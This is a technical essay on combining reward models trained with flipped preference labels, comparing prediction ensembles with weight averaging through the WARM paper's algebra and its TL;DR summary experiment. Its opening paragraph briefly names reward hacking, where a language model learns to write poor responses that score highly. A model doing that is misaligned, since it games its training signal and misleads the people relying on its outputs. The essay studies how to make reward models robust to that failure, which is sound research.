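# Prediction ensembling versus weight averaging of reward models trained on corrupted preference labels

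## Reward models, flipped labels and two ways to combine training runs

A reward model gives a response a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of language model training, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The scores stand in for human judgement. Where they differ from it, the language model can learn to write poor responses that score highly, a failure known as reward hacking.

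Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, and some of those comparisons are wrong (human labellers often disagree). A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine them, hoping that their separate mistakes will cancel. Two simple ways to combine them are to average their scores or to average their parameters. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) argued in *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models") that wrong labels affect these two averages quite differently.

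### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it: $y^+$, which the labeller preferred, and $y^-$, which the labeller rejected. The labeller supplies an order and no marks. To get from orders to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the gap between two scores:

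$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model and $\phi$ stands for its parameters, also called its weights. Training looks for the weights that make the observed preferences most probable, which means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta).$$

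Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a post, the labeller chose the better of two summaries, and the reward model gives that one 1.5 and the other −0.5. The gap is 2, so the model's probability for the labeller's choice is $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and the loss is about 0.13. Adding ten to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only the difference between scores matters.

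*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a simple classifier, and researchers have studied the effects of wrong labels on ordinary classifiers extensively. Their results are at least a reasonable first guess about reward models.

### What a flipped label does to training

A flipped label is a training pair whose preferred and rejected responses have changed places. Take the same two summaries with the same scores, and swap the label. The labelled gap is now −2, the model's probability for the label is 0.12, and the loss jumps to 2.13. The gradient shows what training does about it:

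$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = -\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\nabla_\phi \Delta.$$

Each training step widens the labelled gap with a force proportional to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. That factor is 0.12 for the correctly labelled pair and 0.88 for the flipped pair, where the direction is also reversed, so the flipped label pushes the good summary's score down about seven times as hard as the correct label would push it up. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes a factor of this kind as a weight that emphasises undertrained cases. This emphasis is desirable when the labels are correct, but the better the model has learned the general pattern, the harder a flipped label pulls against it.

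Flipped labels need not do much damage in a very simple model. Suppose a model must give every pair the same reward gap $\Delta$, and a quarter of the labels are flipped. Three pairs in four pull the gap up with force $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and the fourth pulls it down with force $\sigma(\Delta)$. The forces balance at $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.75$, a gap of about 1.1, and training stops there. The noise shrinks the gap but leaves every pair in the right order.

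*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports such a stalemate in a car-racing game. The experimenters used 1,429 comparisons of laps to learn a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Under the ordinary cross-entropy loss, large gradients from the pairs the model ranked wrongly cancelled the gradients from those it ranked correctly, and the weight stalled at 0.5. With a loss function that reduces the influence of wrongly ranked pairs, the weight reached 7.0.

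A large neural network has enough parameters to lower the loss further than the general pattern alone allows, by fitting flipped pairs one at a time using details specific to each pair. This is memorisation, meaning that the network fits flipped labels more often than a model that had learned only the general pattern would.

Memorization of wrong labels tends to come late in training. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early on, the classifier predicted the true class even for many of the wrongly labelled images, but it later reproduced the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases, provided the data have enough dimensions relative to the number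 of examples. At the start, all examples influence the classifier's updates about equally, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction. As the classifier fits that majority, the majority's influence fades and the wrong labels eventually dominate. The usual defence for reward models is to stop early, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

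### The mean of the scores and the score of the mean weights

A run is one fine-tuning of a reward model. Ramé and colleagues trained runs on the same preference data but used a different order of the pairs for each run. They also varied the learning rate (between 0.00001 and 0.0001) and the rate of dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. In some experiments, they started the runs from different checkpoints saved during a single earlier stage of fine-tuning.

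Even differences this small affect the scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten scoring heads trained on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of their scores averaged above 4, a standard deviation of about 2, which is as large as the gap between the two summaries above. The paper attributes this to limited data and randomness in the optimisation. Some of the spread may be harmless, because a head that scores everything two points higher than another ranks every pair identically. But the spread does suggest that averaging has some noise to remove.

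Given $M$ runs with weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$, prediction ensembling keeps all the models and averages their scores for each response:

$$r_{\text{ENS}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_{\phi_i}(x,y).$$

Weight averaging averages the parameters, number by number, into one model, and that model gives the score:

$$r_{\text{WA}}(x,y) = r_{\bar\phi}(x,y), \qquad \bar\phi = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i.$$

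If the score were a linear function of the weights, the two formulas would give the same number. They differ only because the network is non-linear. The dispute over flipped labels is about this difference, which is often small in practice. *Merge and Guide* (2025) compares the two methods for value models, which predict the reward a response will earn and can steer a language model as it writes. Merging the weights gave nearly the same trade-offs between competing goals as running the full ensemble.

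Both methods need $M$ training runs, but an ensemble then has to hold $M$ models in memory and run all of them on every response, while the weight average is one model of ordinary size. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives the requirements at inference as $O(k)$ for an ensemble of $k$ models and $O(1)$ for their average. The difference matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model must score a constant stream of new responses. Ramé and colleagues ensembled only two models there to limit computation, though they averaged the weights of as many as ten. However, an ensemble can combine models with different architectures, whose weights can't be averaged, and its members' disagreement over a response gives an estimate of uncertainty that a single merged model can't provide.

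### Why averaging weights works at all

Averaging the weights of two good networks trained from different random starts generally doesn't produce a good network. One reason is that the order of the hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so unit 12 in one network may have the same function as unit 80 in another, and a plain average blends unrelated units. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) reviews methods that reorder the units before averaging to avoid this problem.

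Plain averaging is safe when two trained networks have linear mode connectivity, meaning that error along the straight line between them in weight space never rises noticeably above the error at the two ends. A rise in error is called a barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random start and varied only the data order and the random distortions applied to the images. For all but the smallest network, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier vanished when the two copies shared the first part of training before training separately. This shared part could be as short as 3% of training for one network and 20% for a larger one on a harder dataset.

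Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights share a very long stretch of training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between image models fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from scratch, even from an identical random start. Ramé and colleagues found the same connectivity in reward models. They tested merged models on out-of-distribution pairs, whose responses came from different sources than the training pairs. When they took a weighted average of two runs' weights, the merged model's ranking accuracy was at least as high as the same weighted average of the two runs' accuracies.

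Shared pre-training is not a guarantee, though. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared many fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another (for that task they used copies that other researchers had trained). The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the starting values of the new output layer, but they fell into separate clusters with large barriers between them. Models in different clusters had learned different rules, with one cluster relying on words the two sentences shared and another taking account of syntax. Ramé and colleagues started all their runs with the same output layer, fitted in advance, which removes the differences in starting values but not in data order.

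Wortsman and colleagues warn that a high learning rate can move a run out of the shared region. Juneja and colleagues note that even if every pair of runs is well connected, the average of three or more may not be good. Tests on pairs of runs are therefore not enough to show that an average of six or ten will be good.

### How to measure memorisation

When experimenters flip the labels themselves, they know which training pairs are wrong, so they can measure the share of flipped pairs that the reward model ranks in the flipped order. We call this share $A_{\text{flip}}$. It is hard to interpret on its own because a preference pair has only two possible orders, so a model that ranks a pair in the flipped order may have memorised the label or may have made a mistake it would have made anyway. Liu and colleagues could count an image as memorised whenever the prediction matched the wrong label,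 because they had ten classes and an ordinary mistake would often land on a different wrong class.

The remedy is to work out how many such mistakes to expect. Let $a$ be the model's validation accuracy, the share of unseen and correctly labelled pairs that it ranks correctly. A model that had memorised nothing would treat the flipped pairs like any unseen pairs. It would rank a share $a$ of them in the true order, and would therefore agree with the flipped label on a share of about $1-a$. Memorisation is the excess:

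$$\text{excess} = A_{\text{flip}} - (1-a).$$

If 2,500 of 10,000 training pairs are flipped and validation accuracy is 75%, a model that has not memorised any labels should agree with about 625 of the flipped ones, or 25%. If it agrees with 1,000, or 40%, the excess is 15 percentage points. Assuming the model has fitted some flipped pairs outright and treats the rest as unseen, it has fitted 500, since 500 plus a quarter of the remaining 2,000 is 1,000. A reader who compared the 40% with a baseline of 50% would wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the noise.

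The baseline holds only if the flipped pairs are about as difficult as the validation pairs, which random flipping ensures. Real labelling mistakes probably cluster on close calls. On pairs so hard that the model gets only 60% of them right, it would be expected to agree with 40% of wrong labels even without memorisation, so the same observation would not be evidence of memorisation. A change in $A_{\text{flip}}$ is also hard to interpret without knowing how $a$ changed, because a model that scored responses at random would agree with half of the flipped labels without having memorised anything.

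### Two claims in one

Ramé and colleagues present their view as a single contrast between the combiners, but it contains two claims that could stand or fall separately.

- Weight averaging discards what only a few runs have learned. Run-specific features, including those that fit flipped labels, fade in the average, while shared features, which nearly every run learns, survive. If so, the merged model should agree with flipped labels less often than its members do, without losing accuracy on unseen pairs.
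- Prediction ensembling keeps what its members have memorised. In the paper's words, it "simply memorizes the corrupted samples". If so, the ensemble should agree with flipped labels about as often as its members do.

Both claims are about errors that differ from run to run. Ramé and colleagues concede that if the reward model from every run relies on summary length, the weight-averaged model probably will too.

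Suppose, for example, that the members agree with 40% of flipped labels on average, their ensemble with 36% and their weight average with 32%, and that all of them have a validation accuracy of 75%. Weight averaging has then removed about half of the excess, which partly supports the first claim. The second claim is false, because the ensemble has also removed some of the excess. An experimenter who compared only the ensemble and the weight average would find weight averaging ahead by four points, but would find the same gap if the ensemble had stayed at 40% and the weight average had reached 36%. The experimenter needs the members' average agreement with flipped labels to distinguish the two cases.

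## The theoretical argument that weight averaging filters out memorised noise

Ramé and colleagues support their contrast between the two methods with a small algebraic model. In it, prediction ensembling weights each feature by the share of runs that learned it, and weight averaging weights each feature by the square of that share. Squaring shrinks a rare feature's weight far more than a common one's. If runs memorise flipped labels through rare features, weight averaging should therefore suppress the memorised labels. The algebra is correct, but the model contains no wrong labels, so the assumption that runs memorise them through rare features needs separate support.

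### Features that a run either learns or misses

Ramé and colleagues adapted their model from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which explains the success of weight averaging quite differently. Each input has a true label $y$, either +1 or −1. For a preference pair, $y$ can stand for which response is better, and the model's output $r$ for the reward gap. The input has $F$ parts, one per feature. For example, one part might represent the accuracy of a summary and another its tone. Part $j$ is a vector $x^j$ equal to $y z^j$ plus a little random noise, where $z^j$ is a fixed vector for feature $j$. The fixed vectors of different features are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero.

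A run has two layers. The selector holds a number $f^j$ for each feature, either 0 or 1, and adds up the parts marked 1. A linear classifier $\omega$ then turns the sum into a score. Lin and colleagues proved that with unlimited training data and small enough noise, the best classifier is the sum of the selected features' vectors, $\omega = \sum_j f^j z^j$. The score of a run is then

$$r(x) = \Bigl(\sum_j f^j z^j\Bigr)^{\!\top}\Bigl(\sum_k f^k x^k\Bigr) \approx y\sum_j (f^j)^2\,|z^j|^2 = y\sum_j f^j\,|z^j|^2 .$$

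The products of different features are zero because the vectors are orthogonal, and $(f^j)^2 = f^j$ because $f^j$ is 0 or 1. Each run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, which is close to 1 for a shared feature and close to 0 for a run-specific one.

### From p to p squared

Suppose that $k$ of the $M$ runs have learned a certain feature. Prediction ensembling averages the finished scores, in which the feature counts fully for $k$ runs and not at all for the others, so its coefficient is $k/M$. Weight averaging averages the selectors, which gives $k/M$, and separately averages the classifiers, which gives $k/M$ again. The merged model multiplies the two:

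$$c_{\text{ENS}} = \frac{k}{M} \;\longrightarrow\; p, \qquad c_{\text{WA}} = \Bigl(\frac{k}{M}\Bigr)^2 \;\longrightarrow\; p^2 \qquad \text{as } M \to \infty .$$

Ramé and colleagues compare weight averaging to an "AND-mask", since information has to be present in both layers to get through. Within one run, the selector and the classifier either both have the feature or both lack it. The merged model in effect pairs every run's selector with every run's classifier. If $k$ of the $M$ runs have the feature, only $k^2$ of the $M^2$ pairings have it on both sides.

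Weight averaging therefore gives a feature with $p = 0.9$ a weight of 0.81 and a feature with $p = 0.1$ a weight of 0.01. The common feature keeps 90% of its ensemble weight and the rare one keeps 10%, but both lose the same absolute amount, 0.09, because $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$ is symmetric around one half. A single rare feature already has little weight in the ensemble, so squaring only matters for the final ranking when many rare features act together against a few common ones.

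Ramé and colleagues extend the result to $p^L$ for a network with $L$ layers, provided that similar assumptions hold at every layer. They leave weaker assumptions to future work. The ensemble's coefficient stays at $p$, because a run that has learned the feature has it in all its layers. The formula is hard to take literally for a deep network. With 24 layers, a feature that nine runs in ten learn would have a coefficient of only about 0.08 after weight averaging. But real fine-tuning runs start from the same pre-trained weights, or nearly the same, and averaging preserves whatever the runs have in common.

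The limits also assume a very large number of runs, whereas Ramé and colleagues merged between two and ten. For finite $M$, the count $k$ follows a binomial distribution with mean $Mp$ and variance $Mp(1-p)$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c_{\text{WA}}\bigr] = p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{M}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[c_{\text{ENS}}\bigr] = p .$$

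With $M = 1$ there is nothing to average, so both expressions give $p$. With $M = 2$, the weight-averaging coefficient is halfway between $p$ and $p^2$. A feature with $p = 0.1$ has an expected coefficient of 0.055 with two runs, 0.025 with six and 0.019 with ten.

### One flipped pair, worked through

Suppose a training pair has a flipped label. One shared feature, with $p = 0.9$, points to the response that is really better. Twenty run-specific features, each with $p = 0.1$, happen to point to the other response, so a run can use them to fit the flipped label. All 21 features are equally strong.

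Under prediction ensembling, the shared feature has an expected weight of 0.9 and the twenty others have a combined expected weight of $20 \times 0.1 = 2.0$, so the ensemble ranks the pair in the flipped order. Weight averaging gives the following expected weights.

| Runs averaged | Shared feature | Twenty run-specific features together | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 2.00 | flipped |
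| 2 | 0.855 | 1.10 | flipped |
| 3 | 0.840 | 0.80 | true, barely |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.50 | true |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.38 | true |
| no limit | 0.810 | 0.20 | true |

In the limit of many runs, the shared feature dominates by four to one, so weight averaging undoes the memorisation that the ensemble keeps. With two runs, the merged model still gets the pair wrong, but by a much smaller margin than the ensemble. If the theory is right, a test that merges only two runs could therefore understate how much weight averaging can help.

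The outcome depends heavily on how many run-specific features oppose the shared one. With these probabilities, a large ensemble restores the true order when there are fewer than nine, and weight averaging in the limit restores it when there are up to 80. Only weight averaging works from nine to 80, and neither method works beyond 81.

The cases with fewer than nine opposing features count against the claim that an ensemble keeps what its members have memorised. If five run-specific features oppose the shared one, a single run ranks the pair in the flipped order about 11% of the time (with many ties), but a large ensemble reliably ranks it correctly because the shared feature contributes 0.9 and the opposing features contribute 0.5 in total. With twenty opposing features, a single run ranks the pair in the flipped order about 64% of the time, and a large ensemble almost always does. In this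 model, ensembling makes the members' usual ranking more consistent, so it removes memorisation that is uncommon among them and entrenches memorisation that is common. Weight averaging has its clearest advantage where most runs memorise the same pair, but each through different features.

### The gap between the combiners as a matter of curvature

The difference between the combiners can also be worked out without any assumption about features. Write $\delta_i = \phi_i - \bar\phi$ for the displacement of run $i$ from the average weights, and expand its score around the average:

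$$r_{\phi_i} \approx r_{\bar\phi} + \nabla r^\top \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_i .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the score, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The displacements sum to zero, so averaging this expression over the runs removes the middle term and leaves

$$r_{\text{WA}} - r_{\text{ENS}} \approx -\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_i .$$

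For two runs with weight difference $d = \phi_1 - \phi_2$, the displacements are $d/2$ and $-d/2$, and the gap becomes

$$r_{\text{WA}} - r_{\text{ENS}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{8}\, d^\top H\, d .$$

When the score is linear in the weights, $H$ is zero, so the combiners agree exactly. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives a looser condition. The combiners agree up to third-order terms if the runs differ only in directions where the Hessian vanishes, even if it is large in other directions.

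The algebraic model is a special case of the expansion. Suppose one of two runs has learned a feature, so its selector and classifier entries are both 1, while the other run's entries are both 0. The score is the product of the two entries, so $d^\top H d = 2$. The formula then gives a gap of $-1/4$, which equals the difference between the coefficients, $1/4 - 1/2$. When both runs have learned the feature, $d$ and the gap are both zero.

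Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) used the expansion in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* to argue that a weight average can stand in for an ensemble. The predictions of individual networks differ by an amount proportional to the distance between their weights, whereas those of the weight average and the ensemble differ only by an amount proportional to the square of that distance. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, successive snapshots of one network gave the same label to at most 87% of the test images, while the weight average of the snapshots and their ensemble agreed on 95%. The filtering argument relies on differences like those in the remaining 5%.

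The expansion does not determine the direction of that difference. For weight averaging to reduce memorisation, the reward gap in favour of the flipped label must be smaller at the midpoint between two runs' weights than the average of the gaps at the two ends. The algebraic model guarantees this for every feature that only some runs have learned. There is no such guarantee for real networks, and in one comparison in *Merge and Guide* the ensemble did slightly better than the merged model. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) notes that theoretical results about merging fully trained networks are limited in general.

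Doubling the distance between runs quadruples the second-order term, so a stronger filter needs runs that are further apart, but weight averaging stops working when they are too far apart. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), an earlier paper led by Ramé, found that weight averaging and ensembling performed similarly when the hyperparameters came from a mild range. With extreme hyperparameters, both performed worse, but weight averaging declined much more. In their slides on WARM, Ramé and colleagues say that weight averaging matches or beats ensembling unless the runs start without an output layer fitted in advance.

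### How much of a fine-tuned network behaves like the model

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues expand the score of a two-layer network that starts from pre-trained weights and moves only a little during fine-tuning. The score has four parts:

- the score of the pre-trained network
- a linear part, from changing one layer while the other stays as it was
- a bilinear part, from multiplying the changes in the two layers
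- a small error from the kinks in the activation function.

Prediction ensembling and weight averaging have exactly the same pre-trained score and linear part. Apart from the small error, they differ only in the bilinear part, which is the only part Ramé's model contains.

The worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a fraction $\lambda$ of every feature's effect comes through the linear part, where both combiners give it $p$. Its coefficient under weight averaging is then, in the limit of many runs,

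$$\lambda p + (1-\lambda)p^2 = p^2 + \lambda\,p(1-p).$$

This is the finite-$M$ formula with $\lambda$ in place of $1/M$. Averaging a thousand runs of a network that is half linear in this sense filters no better than averaging two runs of a fully bilinear one. For the pair with twenty opposing features, weight averaging restores the true order only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.36. Fine-tuning that barely moves the weights would probably have a $\lambda$ above this threshold, because the product of two small changes is much smaller than either change alone.

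Wortsman and colleagues carried the comparison from scores to losses. Their approximation simplifies when there are only two possible answers, as in a preference pair. For two runs whose reward gaps on a pair are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, at equal weight and without their extra rescaling of the scores, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WA}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ENS}} \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\Bigl(-\mathcal{L}'' + \sigma(\Delta)\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)^2\Bigr),$$

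averaged over pairs, where $\Delta$ is the merged model's gap and $\mathcal{L}''$ is the curvature of its loss along the line between the runs. If the loss curves upwards on that line, the first term favours weight averaging. The other term always favours the ensemble, most of all where the runs disagree and the merged model is unsure. If the merged model is undecided about a pair and the runs' gaps differ by 2, this term adds 0.125 to the loss of weight averaging.

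A low loss on a flipped training label means memorisation, so the term that favours the ensemble makes it memorise more than weight averaging does. This agrees with Ramé and colleagues and doesn't depend on rare features. But the term penalises averaging runs that disagree, and it also raises the loss of weight averaging on correctly labelled pairs, because swapping the label reverses the sign of every gap and leaves the term unchanged. Any selective effect on flipped labels has to come from the curvature $\mathcal{L}''$, which may well differ between flipped and correct pairs. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, the approximation correlated strongly with the true difference in loss once they excluded the runs with the highest learning rate.

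### No label in the model is wrong

Ramé's model generates every part of an input from the true label, so every feature a run could learn predicts the true label and none encodes a flipped one. A run that has learned one feature already classifies correctly, and learning the rest only widens its margin. The assumption of unlimited data also rules out memorisation, because a single training pair has no influence on a classifier fitted to infinitely many. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that in their version, the variance from fitting label noise is zero with infinite samples.

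Ramé and colleagues make the connection to flipped labels verbally, writing that features with a low probability carry minor information that "can be used to fit the corrupted training samples". This is plausible, but the derivation doesn't establish it. The worked example needed twenty added features that point the wrong way on one pair, and its numbers are only illustrative. Later work repeats the idea more cautiously. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert modules inside a single reward model, describes merging as "potentially reducing reliance on expert-specific spurious features".

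The model supports the claim about ensembles even less. A feature that only one of $M$ runs has learned enters the ensemble with weight $1/M$. With ten runs, the ensemble gives it a tenth of its original weight and the weight average gives it a hundredth. This difference is large, but a tenth may already be too little to overturn a shared feature. Lin and colleagues point out that ensembles are usually thought to help on familiar data because they reduce the variance caused by overfitting label noise. On that view, an ensemble should memorise less than its members do.

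### Every run sees the same flipped labels

Weight averaging can filter out the flipped labels only if different runs fit them through different features. Ramé and colleagues assume that memorisation occurs "in each run in different ways", but they train all the runs on the same preference data with the same flips. Each run processed 1.28 million training examples (10,000 steps of 128) from a dataset of 123,000 posts, so it probably met each flipped pair several times, whatever order the pairs came in.

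*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that memorisation is run-specific. It analyses a small network whose inputs combine a signal common to their class with a noise vector unique to each example. The network memorises an example by growing its weights along that example's noise vector. A second run on the same data would have the same vector available. If both runs use it to fit a flipped label, it is a shared feature, with $p$ close to 1, and neither prediction ensembling nor weight averaging removes it.

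Weight averaging can fail to filter out memorised noise even at intermediate values of $p$. Suppose the shared feature stays at 0.9 and the opposing features still total 2.0 in the ensemble, but four features at $p = 0.5$ replace the twenty at $p = 0.1$. Under weight averaging in the limit, the shared feature contributes 0.81 and the opposing features contribute $4 \times 0.25 = 1.0$, so the order stays flipped. With the same ensemble total, weight averaging gets this pair wrong however many runs it merges if more than about 40% of runs learn each opposing feature ($p \approx 0.4$ is the break-even point).

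Treating features as either identical or orthogonal also makes the filter look cleaner than it would be in practice. Two runs that memorise the same pair are responding to the same two pieces of text, so their ways of doing it probably overlap in part. Suppose that every run memorises a pair with equal strength, each along its own direction in feature space, and that the cosine between any two directions is $c$. The ensemble keeps the memorised contribution in full. Weight averaging keeps a fraction

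$$\frac{1}{M} + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{M}\Bigr)c .$$

With ten runs, that is 10% if the directions are orthogonal but 55% if their cosine $c$ is one half. An experimenter could estimate $c$ by comparing how different runs represent the flipped pairs, which would test the assumption more directly than measuring accuracy would.

The model also assumes that all runs are equally confident. Lin and colleagues show that a weight average favours whichever model has the larger scale. If one of two runs has both layers scaled up by $\sqrt{5}$, their example of an overconfident model, a feature learned only by that run has 48% of the weight of a feature learned by both, instead of the usual 25%. A run that has memorised many labels may well be overconfident, since fitting a flipped pair means pushing the pair's two scores apart. If so, weight averaging gives more influence to the runs that most need suppressing,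 although the ensemble has the same imbalance.

### Spreading the risk over many spurious features

Lin and colleagues built their version of the model to answer a different question, which was why averaging helps when test data differ from training data. They were also puzzled that ensembling can do better on ordinary test data while weight averaging does better on shifted data. In the image experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, for example, the best ensemble reached 81.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and a comparable weight average reached 81.0%. On five shifted versions of the test, the weight average led by 50.8% to 49.4%.

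Lin and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which predict the label everywhere, from spurious features, which predict it in training but may fail elsewhere. For telling camels, cows and dogs apart, the animal's shape is invariant, while the background and fur colour are spurious. Suppose two models classify a brown dog standing on grass. One relies on shape and background, and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies on shape and fur colour, and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so dog correctly comes first. Lin and colleagues call this pattern "FalseFalseTrue". They found it often in a method that averages the weights of CLIP, a pre-trained image model, with those of a fine-tuned copy. The two models had mean accuracies of 58.1% and 53.8% on five shifted test sets, while the merged model reached 63.0%.

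On this account, averaging helps because it spreads the model's reliance over more spurious features. These features stay in the model, but they rarely all point to the same wrong class. Suppose that two models each use two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common, and that each spurious feature takes a random value with probability 0.9. All three spurious features of one model point to a given wrong class 2.7% of the time, which is enough to outweigh the invariant ones. The combined model makes this error only if at least five of its six spurious features point to that class and none to the right one, which happens about 0.5% of the time. In simulations, accuracy rose from 86.6% for single models to 97.4% for the combination.

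Lin and colleagues also trained small networks on images of digits surrounded by 32 patches. Each patch's colour matched the digit in training but could fail to match it in the test. At a failure probability of 0.8, one network reached 49% accuracy and an ensemble of sixteen reached 65%. When all the patches had the same colour, leaving only one spurious feature to learn, sixteen networks did no better than one (both about 28%). Lin and colleagues tested only prediction ensembles in these experiments because they had no suitable pre-trained model from which to start a weight average.

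The same algebra explains why the combiners differ. When two models are summed rather than averaged, a feature that both have learned gets a coefficient of 4 if the weights are summed and 2 if the outputs are. A feature that only one model has learned gets 1 in either case. If the models share no features, the combiners produce identical rankings. Otherwise, weight averaging does better than prediction ensembling when the shared features are mostly invariant and worse when they are mostly spurious.

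In simulations, the advantage of weight averaging over ensembling is small compared with the gain from combining models at all. When the models shared one invariant and one spurious feature, single models reached about 86%, the ensemble 94.0% and the weight average 94.3%. In another simulation, larger models shared four of five invariant features but only one of twenty spurious ones, and the weight average reached 99.9% against the ensemble's 98.9%. Lin and colleagues conjecture that real models resemble this second case, because there are few invariant features, which most models learn, and many spurious ones. They say they have no rigorous proof.

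A preliminary check compared weight averaging with ensembling for CLIP and a copy of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two models should share useful features for ImageNet's classes, and the weight average beat the ensemble on variants of ImageNet. Weight averaging had no advantage on scenes, car models, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught the copy few useful features.

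### Where the two accounts part

Only Ramé's account addresses agreement with flipped training labels. Lin's model doesn't include memorisation, so it would be compatible with a weight average that memorised as much as the ensemble. But Lin's account predicts an advantage for weight averaging on shifted data even when every training label is correct. If the advantage came entirely from filtering memorised flips, it should disappear with clean labels and grow as the share of flipped labels rises. Measuring the gap between weight averaging and ensembling at several noise levels, on both familiar and shifted data, would help distinguish the two explanations.

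The algebra implies that weight averaging can make an error worse when every run shares it, whereas Ramé and colleagues treat a feature that every run learns as one that probably generalises, apart from the shared reliance on length that they concede. Suppose that every run has learned to prefer longer summaries ($p = 1$), and that three genuine signs of quality, each learned by half the runs ($p = 0.5$), favour the shorter summary of a pair. The ensemble gives the signs of quality a total weight of 1.5 against 1.0 for length, so it picks the better summary. Weight averaging in the limit squares each $p$, which halves the total for the signs of quality to 0.75 but leaves length at 1.0, so it picks the longer summary.

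## The direct test: reward models trained with a quarter of labels flipped

Ramé and colleagues tested their claims by flipping a quarter of the training labels and counting how often merged models and ensembles matched the flipped labels. Merged models matched them less often than ensembles did, but only by a few percentage points. A merged model still matched about twice as many flipped labels as a model that had memorised nothing would.

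### Summaries, labels and flips

The task was to rank summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, a dataset researchers often use to study reward models. Variants of GPT-3 wrote the summaries in the training pairs. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, chose the preferred summary in each pair after reasoning step by step. Ramé and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second summary. They report that this kind of labelling performs about as well as human labelling.

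The reward models were copies of PaLM-XXS. In their slides, Ramé and colleagues give the sizes as 1 billion parameters for the reward models and 340 billion for the labeller. They held out about 5% of the 123,000 posts for validation and swapped the labels of 25% of the training pairs.

The "true" label in this experiment is the one PaLM-L originally assigned. The labels that Ramé and colleagues call clean are unflipped, but they still include PaLM-L's mistakes.

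If each post supplied one pair, each run passed through the data about eleven times instead of the usual once. This repetition makes memorisation easier to study, but probably also more severe than in an ordinary reward model.

### Two runs and three curves

The main experiment used two runs with the same hyperparameters and different data orders. Ramé and colleagues combined them in varying proportions, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that slides from 0 (only the first run) to 1 (only the second). For each group of pairs they plotted three accuracies:

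$$\text{Acc}\bigl(r_{(1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2}\bigr), \qquad \text{Acc}\bigl((1-\lambda)\,r_{\phi_1}+\lambda\, r_{\phi_2}\bigr), \qquad (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(r_{\phi_1})+\lambda\,\text{Acc}(r_{\phi_2}).$$

The first is the merged model's accuracy, the second is the ensemble's, and the third is the average accuracy of the two members.

Ramé and colleagues published these results only as plots. The ranges below come from the axes of the main plots, so they are approximate, and each covers all three curves. On flipped pairs, accuracy means agreement with the flipped label, so lower is better.

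| Group of pairs | Plotted accuracy | Merged model against members' average | Merged model against ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, flipped | 0.45 to 0.49 | lower | lower |
| Training, unflipped | 0.894 to 0.902 | higher | slightly lower |
| Validation | 0.766 to 0.778 | higher | similar or higher |
| Out-of-distribution test | 0.708 to 0.716 | higher | higher |

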